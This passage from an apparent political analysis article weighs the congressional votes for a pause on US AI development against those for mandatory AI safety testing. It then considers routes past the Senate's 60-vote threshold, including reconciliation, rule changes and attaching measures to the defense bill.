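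Publicly declared support for a halt in Congress is far below these numbers. If every signer of Van Hollen's letter returned in January and joined Sanders in voting for a pause, the 18 of them would still be 42 votes short of ending debate and 49 short of overriding a veto. Even that count is generous, because the signers asked Trump only to consider a pause that China joined. In the House, Casar, Ansari, Khanna and Ocasio-Cortez clearly support some kind of halt, though not all the same kind. More members might vote yes if leaders forced them to choose, but few have had to take a position so far.

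Mandatory testing is much closer than a pause to having the votes it needs. If Democrats were united, four Republicans would be enough to end debate, and Hawley and his Tennessee colleague already support it. Jim Banks and John Thune, the Republican leader, have shown interest in reporting rules or a bill on catastrophic risks, though neither has endorsed the testing bill. Trump might also be more willing to sign a testing bill than a pause, because he has already accepted voluntary testing.

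### Ways around the 60 votes

Schumer said that if Republicans would not cooperate, Democrats would act without them, and that one way would be reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass certain budget bills with a simple majority. Reconciliation does not suit a ban, because Senate rules let members strike provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. Republicans tried to get around this in 2025 by tying their moratorium on state AI laws to federal subsidies. Democrats could similarly tax very large training runs or fund testing. A high enough tax would slow development somewhat, but the richest labs could pay it and continue.

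Democrats could also change the Senate's rules so that 51 votes ended debate on any bill, which Van Hollen was willing to consider. They would need 51 of their 56 members to agree, and Trump could still veto a freeze. "We have the power of veto and they want to make deals," Trump said after Schumer's election, mentioning health care, according to WPXI's *Schumer defeats Van Hollen to remain Senate Democratic leader*. While Trump is president, the rule change would help supporters of a freeze very little, because a bill with enough votes to override his veto would already have more than the 60 now needed to end debate.

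A more promising method is to attach AI rules to a bill that Congress has to pass, as members are now doing with chip controls. The only veto Congress overrode in Trump's first term was of the annual defense bill. He had rejected it partly because it did not repeal a law that shields internet companies from lawsuits over what users post. The House voted 322 to 87 to override him, and the Senate voted 81 to 13. Many Republicans voted against him because they wanted what was in the bill. Testing for AI that could design weapons or attack computer networks would fit naturally in a defense bill, but a halt to American AI would not, because many of the members who write that bill want more advanced AI for the armed forces.

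Supporters of a freeze may therefore be working towards 2029, when a new president takes office. The Los Angeles Times reported that possible 2028 candidates had hurried to publish AI proposals, including Governor Wes Moore of Maryland, who announced a plan to regulate AI the day before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill. Before 2029, Democrats could hold votes on a pause to find out who supports one, but Schumer would have to decide that this was worth the risk to his new senators.
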